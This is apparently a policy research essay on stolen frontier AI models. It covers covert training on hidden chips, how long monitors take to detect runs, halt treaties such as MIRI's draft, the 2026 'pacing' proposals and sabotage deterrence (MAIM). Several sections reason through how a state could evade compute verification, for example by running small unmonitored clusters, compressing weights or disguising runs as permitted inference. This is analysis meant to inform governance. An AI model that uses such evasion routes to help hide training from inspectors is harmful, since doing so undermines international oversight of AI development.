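Baker and colleagues want inspectors to verify that declared models were produced as their owners claim. Under such inspections, a thief would have no training records for a stolen model, so it couldn't easily declare the model or anything built directly on it. The thief would have to run both on hidden chips or pretend that it had started from an open-weight model. Checking where models come from could reveal a theft that counting training operations would miss.

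### How much a state could hide

The most detailed public estimate of a covert AI project comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China agree to put their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Commenters on *Additional research for Plan A* quote its main figure. If the US did its part competently, a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

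Scott Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A summary of an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox says about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

Roughly one per cent of the world's frontier chips would be enough to train a successor. As an illustration, applying the range to today's 20.2 million frontier chips gives 20,000 to 280,000 hidden chips. The low end is about enough to train the 9 × 10^25 model in 100 days, and the high end is more than twice what the 5 × 10^26 model requires. In the scenario's future, where the world has far more chips, the median hidden stock is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds it.

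The AI Futures Project is nevertheless fairly confident, because it is answering a different question. Alexander reports its calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo likewise says that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Both claims could be true even if a hidden project trained one successor as good as the stolen model and then fell steadily behind. But under the fourth premise, monitors were supposed to notice the run that trained that successor.

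The estimate also deserves caution because it assumes a treaty that doesn't exist and good American enforcement, and the team that made it favours the treaty. The team writes that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate measures how much a state could hide, not how many months would pass before anyone noticed a run on the hidden chips.

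### Finding out in time

Observers who discover a training run after it has ended learn that the thief has a new model, but they can't undo the training, and the weights may already be on drives in several places. A 90% chance of eventually detecting a run is of little use if most of that chance falls in the year after the run ends.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on when the signs begin. Suppose that observers have a constant chance per month of noticing the project, so that they need *w* months on average. The signs first appear *t* months before training ends, and after noticing, governments need *r* months to confirm the evidence and do something about it. The chance that they notice in time is

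P = 1 − e^(−(t − r)/w)

The table assumes a four-month training run and two months to respond. The last column also assumes the project showed detectable signs for a year before the run, for example while diverting chips or constructing a building.

| Average time to notice (w) | Noticed before the run ends | Noticed in time to respond | Noticed in time, with a year of earlier signs |
|---|---|---|---|
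| 3 months | 74% | 49% | 99% |
| 6 months | 49% | 28% | 90% |
| 12 months | 28% | 15% | 69% |
| 24 months | 15% | 8% | 44% |

These waiting times are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured one for secret AI projects. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months. That case is a poor analogy for a data centre, but it shows that capable organisations can miss a great deal for a year. If detection took about that long, monitoring only the training run would catch roughly one project in seven in time to act.

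Early signs of a training run improve the chance of a timely warning more than better surveillance of the run itself. Halving the average wait for detection from 12 months to six raises that chance from 15% to 28%, while a year of earlier signs would instead raise it to 69%. This is another reason to track chips, since a state has to collect them before it can train. The advantage disappears if the state uses a data centre it already has, as China could.

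A state that steals a model can try to hide its next training run by using fewer chips for longer. With a quarter of the chips, the run takes 400 days, which gives observers longer to notice it. If the frontier keeps its present pace, it will gain about 16 points on Epoch's index in that time, and the state's model will be out of date when it is finished.

Observers may also get a warning without seeing the run. Baker and colleagues note that a state breaking an agreement might refuse to cooperate, and that others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A refusal is visible at once, but it gives no warning where no agreement obliges the state to admit anyone.

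Monitoring can deter a state even if it might miss some training runs. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", who cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state will hold back when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught outweighs what it hopes to gain. But a thief that has finished training a successor to the stolen model already has most of the gain, so late detection deters it only if the penalty is much higher. The next section discusses what that penalty might be.

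### Who is watching in late 2026

No agreement in force gives any state the right to inspect another's training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, but describes what governments could do with it rather than an existing system. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) consider workable approaches available for some agreements and recommend research now to reduce the cost and security concerns of future ones.

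The technical work is still at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record a mathematical fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the originals and check them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres, but in June other researchers were still being asked which of its methods and threats they agreed on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including a group meant to uncover secret projects. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A is one to two years away, but he isn't a neutral judge, because he recommended grants to some of the organisations building it.

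The tracked shipments show that governments are already following chips. Intelligence agencies may also be watching foreign data centres, and they would have good reason to keep that secret. The public evidence therefore can't establish whether the United States would notice a Chinese successor run, but it does show that nobody has a system designed to detect one that other countries could check or rely on.

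Domestic rules do little to fill the gap because they rely on developers' reports. Developers normally do their own count of the training operations that trigger their duties under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. The European Commission might learn about a Chinese run from a company that wanted to sell the model in Europe, but not from a state that secretly trained a successor to a stolen model.

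Most of what outsiders know about Chinese frontier models comes from finished ones. The British and American tests of Kimi K3, for example, measured what the model could do after Moonshot had trained it. If the next Chinese model were a secret successor to a stolen one, governments without inspectors or a well-placed informant might learn of it only when somebody used it.

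## What a pause or a sabotage threat does to the argument

A stolen model ages only while other developers keep building better ones. Under an agreed halt, the more strictly inspectors enforced it, the longer the stolen model would keep its value, so good monitoring would weaken the ageing argument.

### A slower frontier

In the earlier worked example, the thief copied a model that scored 167 on Epoch's index while its own models scored 159.5. The frontier and the thief's own programme both gained 15 points a year. The table shows what happens if an agreement slows both to 5 points a year or stops them.

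| Pace of progress | Frontier after 12 months | Stolen model's distance behind it | Time until the thief's own models match the stolen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 182 | 15 | 6 months |
| 5 points a year | 172 | 5 | 18 months |
| 0 | 167 | 0 | never |

At 5 points a year, the advantage from the theft lasts three times as long, so the total benefit is three times as large. Under a full halt, the thief keeps its 7.5-point gain until the halt ends. A state that expects a halt therefore has a strong reason to steal a model just before the halt begins.

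The result changes if only American developers slow down. If they slowed to 5 points a year while China continued at 15, Chinese models would still match the stolen one after six months and would pass the American frontier after nine, so the theft would make little difference.

However, China may not be able to keep up that pace alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers' lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if they couldn't follow American developers closely. It calls this "drafting", as in cycling. Chinese developers draft by distilling American models, adopting methods American companies have already proven, and sometimes stealing secrets or weights. ChinaTalk concludes that an American slowdown would put the American lead at less risk than many people think.

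That conclusion gives China more reason to steal models. ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing finished models, which would keep new models from Chinese developers who learn from them. A thief inside the company's network would still have access to the models, and each month of delay would keep its stolen copy useful for a month longer.

### The halt as a ceiling

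Supporters of a halt have a good reply. With ordinary progress, the thief's own models would reach 174.5 a year after the theft and 189.5 after two years, whether or not it had stolen anything. Under an enforced halt, the thief has a model at 167, which matches the best existing model, and the agreement stops it and everyone else from openly training a better one. Monitoring then limits how large the thief's advantage can become, though it no longer makes that advantage expire.

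The reply is close to decisive for someone who mainly fears AI far more capable than today's, since a thief with a model stuck at 167 is less dangerous than a whole field with models at 189.5. It is much less comforting to a government that wants to keep its lead, because a single theft could erase that lead for the whole halt, though the two sides might still differ in how many copies they could run.

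During the halt, developers of open-weight models could no longer train a model as capable as the stolen one, so the theft would account for all the danger of misuse by outsiders until defences were ready. But defenders would have to prepare for only one level of capability, because attackers wouldn't get a better model every few months. Biological defences, which take years to develop, would benefit most.

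### Ways past the ceiling

The most detailed draft agreement for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already contained a draft moratorium.

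The 2025 draft deals directly with improvements to old models. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, and the ban on that begins at 10^23 FLOP, far below the 10% addition considered earlier. Inspectors wouldn't need to know how much compute the original training had taken, which solves the counting problem that a stolen model creates. Applied to the examples in earlier sections, the draft gives these results:

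| What the thief does | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adds better tools or lets the model think longer | none | allowed |
| Repeats the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's first reasoning model | 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 | needs approval |
| Trains a small student on the model's answers | 6 × 10^23 | needs approval |
| Trains an equal to the 9 × 10^25 model | 9 × 10^25 | 90 times the limit |

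The second row assumes that DeepSeek's 100,000 chip-hours ran at 5% to 20% of the chips' peak speed, Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning. A thief could therefore make a useful improvement within the limit if the stolen model hadn't already had heavy reinforcement learning, though a thief probably wouldn't seek approval anyway.

A thief who didn't ask permission would need unmonitored chips, and the draft bans clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but less than five months to reach 10^23. Memory is the tighter constraint. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, while a model with one trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, so the thief would have to compress the model to load it.

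A larger gap opens if methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues note that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If a thief's researchers kept up that pace in secret, a run at the 10^24 limit could match the 9 × 10^25 model after about four years. If the stolen model made their research 1.5 times as fast, it would take less than three.

The draft therefore also bans research into better methods. Enforcement relies on the small number of people who can do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview or recruit as informants. A capable stolen model weakens that check by doing some of the researchers' work, so the secret project needs fewer people who might talk.

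The last route is a secret training run on hidden chips. The estimates in the previous section suggest that a state might hide enough chips to train one successor. The ceiling would hold well against a thief with a few chips, and for some years against a thief that relied on better methods, but it would be less reliable against a state that had prepared before the agreement.

### Old models that some states keep and others lock away

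Under the 2025 draft, countries could go on using the models they already had, so a thief would have no better model than the owner. But Scher and colleagues say this approach works only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. If a model could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. They wrote in late 2025. After the Zero Energy results a year later, negotiators might need controls on inference from the start.

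If states agreed to halt training and lock away their most dangerous models, a thief with a hidden copy would be the only one still using such a model, and would keep that advantage as long as the others kept their promise. Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem, because one hidden warhead matters more when nobody else has any. A state that had kept a guarded copy of its own model could restore the balance within hours of discovering the cheating, but a state that had deleted its copy would have to train a new one, which the agreement would forbid.

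The number of chips would limit the cheat too. By the earlier estimates, 16 chips could run about 80 slow agents, if the compressed model worked as well as the original. That would be enough to help a weapons team but not to replace a country's programmers. A thief could run more copies in a monitored data centre by passing them off as permitted inference, unless inspectors checked which model was running.

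The draft's nonproliferation measures mainly control chips and the equipment that makes them. They would do little against a country that already has chips and steals a model. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, which might even help a thief.

Governance is also awkward because the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that approves surprise inspections, and both would have to agree to its proactive decisions. If China were the suspected thief, it could block an inspection of its own sites. Each country could still use its own satellites and spies, which the draft encourages.

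### The 2026 calls to slow down

The calls made in 2026 were for much less than a halt. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing progress deliberately, but didn't ask it to slow anything yet.

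In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He said pacing didn't mean halting training, and hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work before models reached critical capabilities. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wanted agreements with authoritarian governments to address secret violations.

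Other major developers backed him, but policymakers struggled to agree, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He outlined a law that would, among other things, make developers wait before using a much more capable new model to build the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also preferred limits based on a model's capabilities to limits on compute. That choice matters for theft because officials can apply a capability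 limit only to models submitted for testing, and a thief wouldn't submit one.

Anthropic also acted on its own, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become.

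Critics thought this was too little or too hard to check. Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during its first 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered that period absurdly short. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company can verify either the original training date or the new one. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the proposals for testing and audits but doubted they would have real force, and said the outside evaluators were getting less access than the companies had promised.

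These measures would barely slow the ageing of a stolen model. A six-week delay amounts to less than two index points of progress, and it affects one company. The frontier now rises by 15 points a year. If AI speeds up AI research by a factor of at most 1.5, as estimated earlier, the frontier would still rise by at least 10 points a year even if the proposed wait removed all of AI's contribution. Older models would remain in use, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

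The waiting period also gives a thief a small opportunity. A state that copied the new model on the first day could use it for AI research while the owner waited. If the model sped up research by a factor of 1.5, three months of use would gain the state up to a month and a half of ordinary progress.

Anthropic said in its October prospectus that it was delaying training to protect its weights against theft, according to Tech Trenches. Outsiders can't judge how much the protection has improved, but securing weights before any longer pause is the right order, because weights that had already been stolen would keep their value during the pause.

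### How a sabotage threat is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would stick to a voluntary moratorium that nobody can verify or enforce. Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), relies on each state's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects. A government that sees a rival making a bid for dominance would disable the rival's project before it succeeds, and because both sides know this, both should be deterred from trying.

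They describe a ladder of escalating actions:

1. Spying on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want rivals to notice an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, they say that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were building the next generation autonomously. They think such a project would be easy to attack because it needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily.

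### Whether a stolen model is a target

A state that only runs a stolen model is a poor target for sabotage. It has no training run to degrade, and it can store spare copies of the weights anywhere. Its computers do the same kind of work as a commercial chatbot's, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers. They propose inspections to tell the two kinds of data centre apart, but a state running a stolen model has good reason to refuse them.

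A thief that used the model for automated research would be easier to find. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 fast agents and their experiments could occupy more than 200,000 chips, enough for satellites to see the site. Sabotage would also be a setback, because the thief could restore the weights from a backup but would struggle to replace the chips. MAIM is therefore more useful against a thief trying to overtake the owner than against one using the model for hacking or weapons.

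The escalation ladder includes theft as a form of covert sabotage. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, explained that stealing weights narrows the gap between states, much as damaging the leader's project would. Theft narrows the gap only while the stolen model is current. If the model ages quickly, the gap reopens and the lagging state must steal again or turn to more destructive methods.

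### Whether theft makes sabotage more likely

A state that can steal the finished model has less reason to destroy the project that makes it. Wildeford and Delaney think theft might let China stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind, which would make American domination less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work, which could make perfect security for weights dangerous.

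But a thief that already holds a copy gains from sabotage as well, because stopping the owner also stops the copy from ageing. Suppose that in the worked example sabotage freezes the frontier for six months from the day of the theft. The thief stays level with the frontier for those six months, and by the end its own models have caught up too. The thief would have to stop several American companies at once to do this, though. The owner may also strike back when it discovers the theft, as the United States does in *AI 2027*.

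Whether a lagging state chooses theft or sabotage probably depends on the pace of progress. As long as a six-month lag means a modest difference in ability, the state can settle for stealing a model now and then. If automated research packed several years of ordinary progress into six months, a stolen model would be out of date almost at once, and sabotage would look more attractive. Fast ageing would then make theft less worrying but conflict between states more likely.

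Weight security complicates MAIM further because the same defences keep out spies who want to watch a project and thieves who want to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues aim their security measures at terrorists and small pariah states. A company could stop those attackers and still be open to Chinese spying, but it would have to accept that China might also take the weights.

### The critics and the reply

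Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a rival may not know which one should prompt a response. Governments can also misjudge a foreign model's abilities, and a developer can rebuild a wrecked data centre. The threat might not be credible either. China would risk a great deal by sabotaging an American project, since the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

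MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the whole institute's, focuses on the red line. It argues that waiting until fully automated research begins leaves little time to respond, and that models can still gain abilities after the main training run, gains that a foreign government would struggle to monitor from a distance. The essay also notes that states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

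The essay also argues that sabotage is unlikely to stop a project. Developers save their work during training, so they can go back to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the author had seen, spying, cyberattacks and physical strikes slowed AI development but never halted it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard, because it works by pre-emption and so doesn't require a state to survive a first strike or prove who sabotaged it. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter, since the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. Even a determined rival would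 have to spend resources protecting its project, which would slow it down.

Their points about retaliation and vagueness are sound. Their answer about time is weaker when the project begins with a theft. A thief that steals an automated researcher skips the years of visible development that would normally warn its rivals, and can start the recursion as soon as it has enough chips. They say inspections could support earlier red lines, but a state would first have to admit the inspectors.

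MIRI's essay proposes drawing the red line at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, before anyone trains a dangerous model. That would help against thieves, who need chips for research whatever they have stolen. But it would give up some benefits of advanced AI, and would probably still miss a thief who needed only a couple of thousand chips to run a stolen model already good at breaking into networks.
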